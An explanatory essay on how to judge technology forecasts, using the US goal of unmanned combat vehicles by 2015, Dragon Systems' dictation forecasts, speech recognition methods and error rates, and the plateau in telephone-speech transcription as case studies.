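# Forecasts of speech recognition, driverless cars and home robots, and what they show about technology timelines

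## What counts as a forecast coming true

People have expected speech recognition, driverless cars and household robots to arrive soon, on and off, since the 1960s. Engineers, companies and futurists gave dates for all three, and many of those dates passed without the technology they had described. Some people now cite this record as a reason to expect AI later than its forecasters do. Whether it is a good reason depends partly on which forecasts failed and by how much, but old predictions are often worded too loosely to tell.

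Speech recognition is the use of computers to turn spoken words into text. People hoped it would end typing. A doctor or an office worker would speak at an ordinary pace and get a clean letter, and correcting any mistakes would take less effort than typing the letter.

A driverless car drives itself with no one at the wheel, though people dispute how much remote help the term allows. Its passengers could sleep or work. People who cannot drive because they are blind, very old or too young could go where they liked. Roads would also be safer, since software does not get drunk or fall asleep.

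The home robot in these forecasts is a machine that moves around an ordinary house and does the physical chores. People hoped for a single machine that, like a servant, could take care of the dishes, the laundry and the toys on the floor without anyone rearranging the house for it.

### Demonstration, dependable operation and widespread use

Someone who predicts that computers will take dictation in ten years may mean any of three events, which can be decades apart.

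The earliest milestone is a demonstration, in which a system performs the task once or a few times under conditions its makers or organisers chose. For dictation, that might mean one practised speaker, a quiet room and a vocabulary the engineers know in advance. Dependable operation means the system performs the task day after day for ordinary users, with failures rare enough that they accept them. A dictation system must then handle unfamiliar speakers, accents, colds and background noise. Widespread use means a large share of the people who could use the technology do use it. The forecaster has to state the share, because "commonplace" can mean a tenth of all offices to one reader and nine tenths to another.

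Demonstrations, dependable operation and widespread use face different obstacles. In a demonstration the system has to succeed only once, and the engineers can keep trying until it does. To be dependable, it must also handle the odd cases the demonstration left out, and nobody knows beforehand how many there are. Widespread use also depends on price, law, habit and how quickly people replace what they already own, so it can lag for years after the engineers have finished. If every new car were driverless from tomorrow, and owners replaced a fifteenth of all cars each year, it would still take seven and a half years for half the cars on the road to be driverless. In practice it would take longer, because buyers would not all switch at once.

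If a forecaster predicts that cars will drive themselves within ten years, and one laps a test track in year nine, the forecaster can fairly say the prediction came true. A neighbour who still drives to work thirty years later can fairly disagree, because the neighbour is judging the forecast by everyday use rather than by a demonstration.

For speech recognition there is a standard number that helps to tell a good demonstration from a usable product. Researchers line up the computer's transcript with what the speaker actually said and count the wrong words (substitutions), the missing words (deletions) and the added words (insertions). The word error rate is then

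word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A speaker says "please send the signed contract to Martin before noon tomorrow", and the computer prints "please send signed contact to Martin before noon on tomorrow". It has dropped "the", replaced "contract" with "contact" and added "on". Three errors in ten spoken words give a word error rate of 30 percent. The rate can pass 100 percent, because a system can add any number of words that nobody said. It also counts every error equally, although losing "the" does no harm here and "contact" might lead to Martin getting the wrong document. Even a rate of 5 percent leaves about fifteen mistakes on a page of 300 words. The rate describes only the recordings tested, so a low figure for one careful reader in a quiet room shows only how the system performed in that demonstration.

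### Forecasts, targets and promises

A forecast is a belief about what will happen. The person who holds it may have no influence over the outcome and may even dread it. A target is what someone intends to bring about. A sensible person can set a target they expect to miss, because they think people get further with an ambitious date than with none. A promise to buyers or investors brings in money or orders now for something due later, so the person making it gains from naming an early date whether or not they believe it.

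A missed forecast is direct evidence that someone misjudged the pace of a technology. A missed target is much weaker evidence of that, and a broken promise may come from bad judgement or bad faith. One sentence can be a forecast, a target and a promise at once, as when a chief executive tells shareholders that the product will ship next year. The clues to how it was meant are what the speaker said about the odds, who was listening, and who stood to lose money if it proved wrong.

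Forecasts also differ in their horizon, which is the number of years between the date a forecast is made and the date it is about. A forecast made in 1990 about 2000 has a ten-year horizon. A five-year error is modest for a forecast with a thirty-year horizon but large for one with a two-year horizon.

### A third of combat vehicles by 2015

One dated statement about driverless vehicles is worded unusually precisely because it is law. Section 220 of *Public Law 106–398*, which took effect on October 30, 2000 and contains the U.S. defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" to field enough remotely controlled equipment that a third of their "operational ground combat vehicles" would be unmanned by 2015. Congress set a parallel goal for long-range strike aircraft, to be met by 2010.

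The definitions at the end of the section change its meaning a good deal. Congress counted autonomous, semi-autonomous and remotely controlled systems, so long as the forces could deploy, re-task, recover and redeploy them, so a fleet driven entirely by soldiers using remote controls would have been enough. "Operational ground combat vehicles" covered only those that the Army acquired through its Future Combat System, a planned family of new vehicles, some with crews and some without, so the tanks already in service did not count.

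The goal was a target rather than a forecast, as both the word "goal" and the money suggest. Congress reserved $100 million for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, to run demonstration programmes with the armed services. The idea came from John Warner, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. In Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000), he conceded that the deadlines "are a challenge" and explained that now and then somebody like him has to fire a shotgun into the heavens to get attention. A columnist wrote in *Senators Love Robots* (2006) that nobody had literally expected the goal to be met. That claim was made in hindsight and is probably too sweeping, but it fits Warner's account.

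Later writers overstated Congress's goal. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), written by a committee of experts advising the Army, said that Congress "has mandated" that at least one in three future Army combat systems be unmanned, then concluded that such vehicles "will definitely be part of the future Army". The report thus turned a goal into an order, and then into a prediction. The column *Senators Love Robots* extended the goal to a third of all military vehicles, in the air and on the ground, by 2015. Anyone who collects failed forecasts from retellings like these will score a bolder claim than Congress made.

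The one-third figure failed as a target. Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, said before the deadline that the Army would fall well short. She called the figure "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* (a UGV is an unmanned ground vehicle).

A strict reader of the statute might declare its goal void, because the fleet of which Congress wanted a third largely failed to appear. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, traced what became of the Future Combat System in *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012). The Army had meant to put one self-driving system into as many as thirteen types of vehicle, nine with crews and four without. By 2011 it had deferred, replaced or cancelled all thirteen,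 and the Future Combat System itself was over. GAO's list covers only vehicles meant to carry that system, so it does not prove that the programme delivered nothing.

GAO's account also shows that, of the three stages, the technology had reached demonstration, but nobody had begun to measure how dependably it operated. The contractor, General Dynamics Robotic Systems, had put the self-driving system on nine different vehicles, none of them from the Future Combat System. It had shown the system avoiding obstacles and following a lead vehicle over varied terrain at moderate speeds, but not at the higher speeds the Army required. About 90 percent of the hardware and 75 percent of the software was complete, though the missing software included some of the hardest parts, such as safely following a soldier on foot. The Army cancelled the work before independent operational testing, in which an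 outside party tries a system away from the controlled conditions of the contractor and the Army.

Simpler machines did better. McMillan and McPhee (2014) reviewed the Pentagon's plans for ground robots from 1991 to 2004 in *An Analysis of the First Fifteen Years of the Department of Defense*. They concluded that the systems fielded under those plans were all basically remote-controlled, and that the more advanced technology had not reached users. But by the end of 2004, according to a figure they cite, soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan had sent the Talon, a small robot that helped them find and remove roadside bombs, on about 20,000 missions. If Congress had asked only for "robots in combat zones", the same history would count as an early success.

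The 2000 article with Warner's shotgun also contained real forecasts. Paul Hoeper, who was in charge of buying weapons for the Army, told the reporter that developing unmanned ground vehicles by 2015 would not be a problem, but using them well enough to win battles would be difficult. Philip Condit, the head of Boeing, thought unmanned bombers and tanks would be fairly easy to develop and test, but the hard part would be finding the money to build them in quantity.

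Both men's forecasts were closer to what happened than the target was. Hoeper was right if "developing" means demonstrating the technology, but wrong if it means having a self-driving combat vehicle ready for production. Besides the contractor's trials, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile DARPA desert race in 2005, as McMillan and McPhee recount. Condit singled out cost, which Shyu later blamed along with the technology. His forecast was also close to a promise to a buyer. Boeing was already developing an unmanned combat aircraft, and it became the prime contractor for the Future Combat System.

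The National Research Council committee of 2002 was more pessimistic than either. It found no evidence that the vehicles of the day could perceive terrain well enough to cross open country at useful speeds under combat conditions. Without progress on perception and tactical skills, it expected each vehicle to need about four or more people to operate and maintain it, with the ratio of people to vehicles nearing one to one only in "2025 and beyond".

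This has held up fairly well so far. The Army's next attempt, the Robotic Combat Vehicle, began in 2019. Its operators were to ride in other vehicles nearby, and the Army only hoped that one person might eventually control several robotic vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program*. The Army cancelled that vehicle too, officials confirmed in Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts*. By August 2025 it had a successor programme, with a price cap of $650,000 per vehicle, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*. In November 2026, eleven years after the date in the statute, Croxton (2026) described wider use as just beginning in *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*.

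### What a forecast must state

Most of the trouble in scoring these statements comes from five facts that the speakers left out or left vague.

The first step in judging a forecast is to identify the event it predicts, including the stage the technology must reach. Hoeper's "developing" could mean building a demonstration or a finished product, and whether his forecast came true depends on which meaning we use.

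A forecast also needs a place, such as a country, a kind of road or a particular fleet. Congress named a fleet that had been planned but not built, and the goal lost most of its meaning when the programme collapsed.

The third fact is the share of users, or here of vehicles. One-third is a clear figure. Nextgov's *Army secretary wants robot vehicles on the battlefield by 2028* (2018) reports a vaguer goal. Mark Esper, then Army secretary, wanted to "begin fielding" autonomous or semi-autonomous fighting vehicles by 2028, which a handful of vehicles in one unit could satisfy.

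A forecast should give a specific day, or at least the end of a year, because "by 2015" leaves it unclear whether 2015 itself counts. The committee's forecast of "2025 and beyond" has no latest date, so it could be wrong only if the predicted event happened before 2025.

Finally, whether a forecast came true depends on what human help it permits. A remote operator may drive the vehicle the whole time (remote control) or step in only when the vehicle cannot resolve a situation itself (remote assistance). Congress allowed both and did not limit the number of operators, so the Army could have met the goal even if it needed four people per vehicle.

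With all five in place, a forecast made in 2000 might have read: "By December 31, 2015, at least a third of the combat vehicles in the US Army's active brigades will operate in the field with nobody aboard and no more than one soldier controlling each." The Army's inventory and staffing records would have been enough to score it.

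## DragonDictate and the forecast that everyone would dictate

Dragon Systems, a company near Boston, released the first general-purpose dictation program for personal computers in 1990. Users had to pause after every word. In 1997 the company released a program that accepted ordinary connected speech, years before most of the industry thought this possible. The founders, Janet and Jim Baker, had foreseen this advance, but in 1998 the company's management wrongly forecast that within five years a computer that could not take dictation would seem primitive.

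The successful forecast relied on a method that already worked but needed more computing power than ordinary users could afford.

### Choosing the most probable words

In the early 1970s many AI researchers believed that a computer could recognise spoken sentences only if it understood a good deal about them, including the grammar, the speaker and what the speaker was likely to want. They therefore had reason to expect dictation only after computers could understand language. The Bakers, then graduate students, used probabilities instead. In *Enter the Dragon*, Garfinkel's 1998 article about the company, Janet Baker recalls people telling them that this was mathematics, not language.

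*State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* (Makhoul and Schwartz, 1994) describes how a recogniser of this kind first turns sound into a list of numbers. Every hundredth of a second, the program takes a slice of sound about twenty milliseconds long and measures its energy at each frequency. It then finds the closest of 256 stored patterns and keeps only that pattern's number, so a second of speech becomes a hundred numbers.

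The same word gives a different list each time someone says it. Neighbouring sounds also blend into each other. In Makhoul and Schwartz's example, "grey whales", the same vowel occurs twice, with a different shape each time. The recording also has no gap between the two words, although listeners think they hear one.

To deal with this variation, engineers represent each speech sound with a hidden Markov model. It usually has three states, which correspond roughly to the beginning, middle and end of the sound. Each state has a table with the probability of each of the 256 patterns. It also has probabilities that the next slice belongs to the same state or a later one, so a drawn-out vowel can be represented by more slices in each state. The states are called "hidden" because the program has to infer them from the patterns in the recording.

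Suppose the first state produces pattern 17 with probability 0.2, the model moves to the second state at the next slice with probability 0.5, and the second state produces pattern 40 with probability 0.3. That path has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the recording, so programs use the Viterbi algorithm, which keeps only the most probable path into each state at each slice.

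Engineers estimate these probabilities from recordings, then chain the models of single sounds into models of words and sentences. For any candidate word sequence W, the chain gives P(sound | W), the probability of this sound if the speaker said W.

That is not enough to pick the right words, because "let's recognize speech", spoken quickly, sounds like "let's wreck a nice beach". So the recogniser also needs a language model, which gives P(W), the probability that someone would say those words at all. The Bakers calculated it from how often words follow one another in pairs and triples. The aim is to find the words that are most probable given the sound, and by Bayes' theorem

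P(W | sound) = P(sound | W) × P(W) / P(sound)

P(sound) is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect their ranking. The program therefore chooses the words W with the largest P(sound | W) × P(W).

Garfinkel illustrates this with someone mumbling "I love you" to Dragon's 1997 program. The candidates below are his, but the numbers are invented and much larger than real ones.

| Candidate W | P(sound \| W) | P(W) | Product |
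|---|---|---|---|
| I love you | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| I loathe you | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| I love Hugh | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |
| I'll of view | 0.4 | 0.000001 | 0.0000004 |

"I'll of view" fits the sound four times as well as "I loathe you", but its product is 250 times smaller because hardly anyone would say it. If the user had just been talking about Hugh, P(W) should be higher for the third candidate.

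The language model greatly reduces errors. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* reproduces results from a 1994 workshop for a system with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. With no language model, the word error rate was 69.2 percent. Without any knowledge of what the words meant, the system reduced this to 32.8 percent by using word frequencies, 7.4 percent by also using the previous word, and 5.1 percent by using the previous two words.

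### Seven years of pausing between words

The Bakers chose speech recognition as their life's work in 1971, after roughly estimating the computing power it would need. They assumed that chips would keep doubling in power about every two years, and concluded that practical dictation would take 25 to 40 years, according to Tufts University's *Speechless*. It took 26 years. Janet Baker described this estimate about forty years later, when she knew the outcome, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast written down at the time.

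The Bakers went to work at IBM in 1975 and built a program there that recognised connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. It needed about an hour of a large computer's time for each sentence. They wanted to try simpler systems on real users, but IBM's managers thought it was too early. The Bakers left in 1979 and founded Dragon in their living room in 1982.

They simplified the problem by having the speaker pause between words. The pauses mark where each word starts and stops, so the program can match one word at a time. Without pauses, it must also consider every place where a word might start or stop, which Janet Baker said takes a hundred to a thousand times as much computing power. Even with pauses, Dragon's 1984 prototype took 22 seconds to recognise a word. Faster computers and better programming cut this to a fraction of a second by 1990.

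By then Janet Baker had told a conference, "Despite significant unknowns, the prospects of success are now undeniable" (Baker 1987, *State-of-the-Art Speech Recognition*). She gave no date, so her forecast could never be scored.

DragonDictate 30K came out in March 1990 for $9,000, not including the computer. It had a vocabulary of 30,000 words, backed by an 80,000-word dictionary, and users had to pause for at least a quarter of a second between words. Dragon said an experienced user could produce more than 40 words a minute, according to Deseret News' *U.S. company introduces first speech typewriter*. In *Dragondictate (TM)-30k*, her own description of the system, Baker (1989) conceded that it was slower than a skilled typist, though usually faster than handwriting.

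For people who could not type, this was more than enough. Crosby's *The DragonDictate / Speech Recognition FAQ* collects messages that users wrote in the mid-1990s. One had lost a career to repetitive strain injury and was getting through law school by dictating papers of 50 to 100 pages. Another had reached 98 percent accuracy with both of the first two versions, after months of practice with the first but only days with the second. Others reported 10 to 20 words a minute on the Windows version. So DragonDictate worked dependably for a small group with a strong reason to put up with it, while everyone else kept typing.

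Price was one obstacle, but it fell quickly. VoiceType, which IBM designed with Dragon, cost about $7,200 in 1991 and recognised up to 7,000 words, according to the Los Angeles Times' *IBM Unveils Low Cost PC Run by Voice*. By the summer of 1997 IBM was selling its program that required pauses between words for $49.95, but hardly anyone liked talking that way.

### The calculation of 1993

In December 1989, researchers expected desktop computers to be powerful enough to follow connected speech in three to five years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Voice-Recognition Systems Boom*. IBM's best system for connected speech then ran on a mainframe and took more than an hour to analyse one minute of talk. To keep up with a speaker, it had to become at least sixty times faster, which is about six doublings. At one doubling every two years, faster chips alone would have taken twelve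 years to achieve this.

Makhoul and Schwartz wrote in 1994 that recognition had also become several orders of magnitude faster in a decade, through a combination of better search methods and more powerful computers. By then, off-the-shelf workstations could follow connected speech with a vocabulary of a few thousand words. But a general dictation program for ordinary PCs did not arrive until 1997, seven and a half years after the article, so the researchers' forecast was at least two and a half years too early.

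Late in 1993 the Bakers did a similar calculation. They projected improvements in computer speed and memory, and concluded that the best desktop machines could handle continuous dictation within a few years. The common view in the industry was that a product was at least five years away, and perhaps ten. In the autumn of 1995, pundits still predicted that one would arrive in 2000 at the earliest.

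The Bakers reorganised their company around the calculation. They sold a quarter of it to the disk-drive maker Seagate for $20 million and built a research team of more than fifty people. Dragon unveiled NaturallySpeaking in April 1997 and began shipping it in June. That spring, Dragon demonstrated a version with a vocabulary of 230,000 words to a market analyst, who had not expected to see anything like it so soon.

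The founders were right partly because they had asked a narrow question. They had a method that worked, they knew roughly how much computation it needed, and they lacked only computing power, which had been growing at a steady rate for decades. They could also help make the forecast come true, so it was partly a target. But IBM heard about Dragon's plans, rushed its own continuous-speech program, ViaVoice, through development and had it in shops by August. IBM had decades of speech research behind it, and its success suggests that computers had become fast enough and that Dragon's effort was not the only reason the forecast came true.

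The 1989 forecast is a reason not to make too much of this success. It was also a projection of computing power by people who knew the field, but the date it predicted was too early. The Bakers' calculation is famous because they staked their company's future on it and succeeded.

### The forecast of 1998

NaturallySpeaking cost about $700 at first. IBM priced ViaVoice at $99, and Dragon cut its price to $299 and then $199. Garfinkel cites figures from the sales tracker PC Data showing that Dragon had sold 29,463 copies and IBM 46,182 by the end of 1997. NaturallySpeaking won every major product award at that autumn's COMDEX, the computer industry's big trade show.

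In 1998 Dragon's management predicted that in five years a computer without speech recognition software would seem as primitive as one without a mouse, and that people would dictate letters and e-mail as easily as they talked on the phone. Analysts expected the worldwide market for continuous speech recognition to reach $4 billion by 2001. After the launch, Janet Baker said in an interview in Speech Technology Magazine's *Dragon Slays Robot* that the technology could still improve but that "there are no longer technological barriers to speech becoming mainstream".

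The 1998 forecast was a much looser extrapolation than the founders' 1993 one, which extended a well-measured trend in computer hardware. Dragon's management had no comparable trend to support its prediction that nearly everyone with a computer would change their habits, only an impressive product and a good first year. The forecast was also close to a promise to buyers, since Dragon gained if people believed it.

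Some researchers were already more cautious. Lippmann (1997) observed that commercial recognisers had succeeded only in a few restricted uses. He wrote that many researchers expected them to become commonplace only if they came close to human performance in everyday listening conditions, which they had not done. Price (1998), in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?*, reported that even minor noise could greatly reduce accuracy.

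Sales soon levelled off. No speech program was among PC Data's twenty best sellers in April 2000, Route Fifty (2000) reported. That August, Computerworld's *Dragon dictates its last message* (2000) described the market for continuous dictation as flat and noted that the electronics company Philips had taken its program off retail shelves the year before. The whole speech recognition market shrank in 2002, and the research firm Gartner Dataquest put it at about $130 million for 2003, according to eWeek's *Speech Industry Making Minor, Steady Gains*. The $4 billion estimate was thirty times as large, though the analysts who made it may have counted different things.

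Dragon itself was gone by then. The Bakers sold it in June 2000 to a Belgian competitor, Lernout & Hauspie, for $580 million in shares. Within months newspaper reports suggested that Lernout & Hauspie had invented much of its revenue, and by the end of November it was bankrupt. The Bakers lost most of their money. A company called ScanSoft bought the Dragon software at the bankruptcy auction, and in April 2003 it took over selling IBM's ViaVoice for desktop computers. Dragon's collapse should not count as evidence of weak demand for dictation, as the flat sales do, because it resulted from accounting fraud at another company.

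Microsoft built speech recognition into Office XP, its office software of the time. That could be counted in favor of the 1998 forecast, which was about what computers would have, not what people would do with them. But most users apparently never knew the feature was there, according to LiveScience's *Speech Recognition Software Finally Works*, so they would hardly have found a computer without it primitive. In October 2002, Deseret News' *ViaVoice is best bet for voice recognition* said that dictation could save time for two-finger typists, but that proficient typists should stick to the keyboard.

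### What each mistake costs

Advertisements for dictation compared how fast people talk with how fast they type. But users also have to find and fix the mistakes, which can take longer than dictating.

Suppose you dictate at 120 words a minute and type at 40. A hundred words take 50 seconds to dictate and 150 seconds to type, so dictation is faster only if corrections take less than 100 seconds. At 95 percent accuracy, the program makes about five mistakes in those hundred words, so corrections must average under 20 seconds each. At 80 percent, it makes twenty mistakes and the limit falls to 5 seconds. If you type at 80 words a minute, the limit is 5 seconds even at 95 percent accuracy.

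Suhm, Myers and Waibel (1999), in *Model-based and Empirical Evaluation of Multimodal Interactive Error Correction*, measured how long corrections take. Fifteen people read newspaper sentences to a research system and then fixed its errors. When they could only repeat the words or choose from a list of alternatives, they made 2.3 corrections a minute, or one every 26 seconds. With a keyboard and the list, they made 5.9 to 7.3, or one every 8 to 10 seconds. At 95 percent accuracy, our 40-word-a-minute typist would lose time by repeating misheard words but save time by fixing them on the keyboard. At 80 percent, both methods would be slower than typing.

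People naturally repeat a word when someone mishears them, but this works badly with a computer. The system in this study had already failed on the word once, and it recognised repeated words only about 40 percent of the time. It was only 75 percent accurate on the original sentences, so correcting the output of a good commercial program may have been quicker.

Correcting a commercial program's mistakes could be slow, however. Larson and Mowatt (2003), in *Speech Error Correction*, had twelve beginners dictate paragraphs of about 90 words from an old western, using one of three products. The participants averaged 102 words a minute while dictating, but only 10 when correction time was included. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by ruling out ordinary keyboards and choosing a desktop microphone that increased the number of errors. Participants who used voice commands to select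 misrecognized words were by far the slowest, partly because the program often typed those commands into the text, adding more words to correct.

Larson and Mowatt also report a 1999 study by Karat and colleagues that gives a fairer comparison. Its participants copied text at 32.5 correct words a minute on a keyboard and 13.6 by voice. Those who spent weeks with the software reached 25.1 by voice, still slower than typing. Suhm and Myers (2001), in *Multimodal error correction for speech user interfaces*, report that the same researchers did a follow-up study the next year and found that people could eventually create text faster by dictating, but only after long practice. A buyer therefore had to accept weeks of slower writing before dictation could save time.

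A small improvement in accuracy, from 95 to 97 percent, removes two in every five mistakes and raises the limit in our example from 20 seconds to 33. By 2003 the software had improved about this much, at least for patient users. Testers who had practised speaking clearly and set the program for maximum accuracy found one or two errors in every 50 words, according to eWeek's *Tool Helps Users Speak Up*. They still recommended it only to people who needed or strongly wanted an alternative to the keyboard. If typing speed and error rates were all that mattered, many slower typists should have switched by then.

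### Noise, privacy and composing aloud

Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Computerworld in 2000 that dictation was struggling because of old typing habits, not shortcomings in the technology. The correction studies show that the technology did have shortcomings, but she was right that accuracy was not the only problem.

Buyers of the first NaturallySpeaking had to read aloud for about 45 minutes to train it on their voices. Then they needed a quiet place to work where nobody minded hearing them. One of the DragonDictate users in Crosby's collection wrote that his employer gave all such users private offices, because colleagues could ignore ordinary conversation but found the stop-and-start speech maddening. A newspaper reporter said the people around him no longer noticed. Another user had found no way to dictate personal e-mail without colleagues overhearing. Continuous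 dictation removed the pauses, but people nearby could still hear what was being dictated.

Many people also find it hard to compose aloud. In *The Limits of Speech Recognition*, Shneiderman (2000) argued that speaking uses some of the short-term memory that people need for solving problems, while typing leaves more of it free. In his earlier experiment with sixteen people using a word processor, voice commands made most tasks 12 to 30 percent faster. But when people had to memorise mathematical symbols, move down a page and type them, those who said "page down" kept scrolling back to look again, and had more trouble than those who used a mouse.

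That result comes from one task with sixteen people, and the task tested commands, not dictation. But Shneiderman also cites a 1999 study by Karat and colleagues in which everyone took longer to compose text than to copy it, and the difference was greater for those who dictated. Most office workers compose text rather than copy it, and someone who spends most of the time deciding what to write gains little from getting the words down three times as fast.

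Later accounts suggest that accuracy was a major obstacle to dictation, but not the only one. A spokesman for Nuance, as ScanSoft renamed itself, told LiveScience in 2007 that Dragon had caught on with the mass market only in 2004, when a new version became accurate enough. He said that sales had grown by 30 percent a year since, but would not give Dragon's revenue. If he was right, poor accuracy had been holding many buyers back. In 2010 Pogue, in *Talk to the Machine*, reported 99.9 percent accuracy in his own tests, with no training session. He still called speech recognition "plan B", and thought most people who used it wished they didn't have to. A technology columnist with a good microphone is not a typical user, but by his account the keyboard remained the first choice even when the software made very few mistakes.

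Peter Fleming, a speech recognition consultant, discussed the early continuous programs in *Continuous Dictation*, an undated column in Speech Technology Magazine. He expected more and more people to accept dictation gradually, but thought it would never become the universal way to enter text. Keyboards and mice would stay everywhere, partly because many people work in noisy places and others might overhear them. His forecast was much more accurate than that of Dragon's management because he considered where people work.

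### A straight line or a constant percentage

LiveScience put NaturallySpeaking's accuracy at about 75 percent in 1997 and 95 percent in 2007, so the error rate fell from about 25 percent to 5 percent in ten years. Even a forecast of accuracy alone, such as when the error rate will reach 1 percent, requires an assumption about how the rate will fall over time.

One way to extrapolate is to draw a straight line through the two points. The error rate fell by 20 percentage points in ten years, or 2 points a year, and at that pace it would reach 1 percent in 2009. Another way is to assume that the rate falls by the same proportion every year. It fell to a fifth in ten years, which is about 15 percent a year, and at that pace it would reach 1 percent in 2017.

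| Year | Straight line | Constant percentage decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 25% | 25% |
| 2002 | 15% | 11% |
| 2007 | 5% | 5% |
| 2009 | 1% | 3.6% |
| 2017 | below zero | 1% |

A straight line and a constant percentage decline both fit the two measurements perfectly, but they give dates eight years apart. The straight line cannot be right for long, because it soon falls below zero errors. The constant percentage decline also agrees better with earlier experience. Makhoul and Schwartz reported in 1994 that error rates in research tests had fallen more than fivefold over the previous decade, about the same proportion as in LiveScience's figures.

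Another measurement between 1997 and 2007 should help only if it was made under the same conditions, since mixing results from different conditions could produce almost any date. eWeek's 2003 test found an error rate of 2 to 4 percent, which fits neither the straight-line estimate of 13 percent for that year nor the constant-percentage estimate of about 9.5 percent. But eWeek's testers had practised and used the most accurate settings, while LiveScience's 2007 figure was for a program straight out of the box.

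A straight-line forecast is too early when errors shrink by a constant percentage, but too late when computing power grows by a constant percentage. If a computer is eight times too slow for a task and computer speeds double every two years, computers will be fast enough after three doublings, or six years. A forecaster who expects every two years to add the same amount of speed as the first two will predict fourteen. Neither a straight line nor a constant-percentage curve allows for a plateau like the one speech researchers ran into after 2001.

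## How speech recognition stalled and then improved again

Dictation programs kept improving after 2001. The plateau was in transcribing telephone conversations between two people, which is harder because people on the phone mumble, restart their sentences and laugh in the middle of words, while someone dictating speaks clearly so that the computer can understand. Researchers treated these calls as a main test of progress, so when the error rate almost stopped falling, some observers concluded that the whole field had failed.

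### The telephone tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests, giving every research group the same recordings and scoring the transcripts. The 2000 test contained about 43,000 words. Half came from Switchboard, a collection of calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and half from CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. NIST (2000) reported a word error rate of 25.4 percent for the best single system and 30.0 percent for one that Dragon had built in 1998. In 2002 the best system had an error rate of 23.9 percent on a new set of calls.

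The error rate fell again during a large speech programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded from 2002 to 2004. *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006) reports that the most accurate system of 2003 had an error rate of 20.4 percent on that year's test, and that IBM's 2004 system cut this to 16.1 percent. *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2005) reports that another team in the programme cut its error rate from 17.5 to 13.5 percent on a different set of calls.

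NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists test rounds that include telephone calls until the autumn of 2004, and only meetings from 2005 to 2009. So the famous plateau consists of two slow years, a drop of about a fifth, and then a long period without NIST tests of telephone speech.

### Why more speech and faster computers helped so little

To achieve the gains of 2004, Prasad and colleagues increased their training recordings from 370 hours to 2,300. In a simplified version of their system, this sixfold increase lowered the error rate on the 2003 test from 24.6 to 23.0 percent, removing about one error in fifteen. Adding the new transcripts to the language model lowered the rate further, to 21.5 percent.

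Computing time mattered even less. The team's 2003 system had no time limit and took eight hours to process each minute of speech. Its 2004 system took 18 minutes for the same amount and made fewer errors.

Both systems still relied on hidden Markov models, the statistical method that Dragon had used. That method simplifies speech in ways that extra data cannot correct. It scores each short slice of sound largely by itself, and its language model usually uses only the previous two or three words. Suppose someone says "the letters that came on Tuesday were torn" and slurs the verb. The choice between "was" and "were" depends on "letters", five words earlier, but a model limited to "on Tuesday" cannot use it. A million more sentences would only improve the estimate of how often each verb follows "on Tuesday". A faster computer can compare more candidate sentences, but if the model assigns the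 wrong one a higher probability, a more thorough search will still return it.

Roger Moore, a British speech researcher, calculated how much speech this method would need to match a human listener. Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, used another group's published results on news broadcasts. In one series, the error rate fell from 26.4 percent with 8 hours of training speech to 21.0 percent with 140 hours. Each tenfold increase in data subtracted roughly the same number of percentage points, about 4.3, so the series approximately follows

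word error rate = 21.0 − 4.3 × log₁₀(hours / 140)

Moore estimated from this study that a recogniser would need 3 to 10 million hours of speech to get every word right. A later study by the same group gave 600,000 to 800,000 hours. Moore reckoned that a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours of speech and an 80-year-old about 150,000. With 10,000 hours, a recogniser would still get 10 to 20 percent of words wrong.

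Even these figures were optimistic, because they were based on a straight line. If each tenfold increase in data instead removed the same percentage of the remaining errors, the series above would need billions of hours to reach a 5 percent error rate. Moore concluded that researchers needed a different approach, whose error rate would fall faster as data increased.

### An obituary for speech recognition

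In *Rest in Peas* (May 2010), the writer Robert Fortner declared speech recognition dead. He argued that computers' accuracy had "topped out at 80%" in 2001, while people reached as much as 98 percent, so computers made ten times as many errors.

The 80 percent figure was fair for 2001 but out of date by 2004, when the best systems reached about 84 to 86 percent on their tests. Fortner had used NIST's curve for Switchboard, which ended in 2002. A commenter on EconLog (2010) pointed out that another curve in the same chart, for conversational speech, continued to 2004 and was still improving. Fortner also wrote that NIST stopped testing conversational speech in 2002, but it tested telephone calls until 2004 and meetings until 2009. The tenfold gap between computers and people was also too large. Professionals whom Microsoft and IBM later paid to transcribe the 2000 test had overall error rates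 of roughly 6 to 9 percent, so the best computer in 2000 had made three or four times as many errors as people.

Fortner's next premise was that adding data or computing power "made no difference". He cited researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who found in 2006 that doing so left accuracy unchanged. The premise is exaggerated, since extra data accounted for much of the improvement in 2004, but he was right that the returns were small.

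He also dated the core of the technology to the 1950s and 1960s. Hidden Markov models actually entered speech recognition in the 1970s, but IBM's 2004 advances were refinements of them, so the method was indeed about thirty years old by then.

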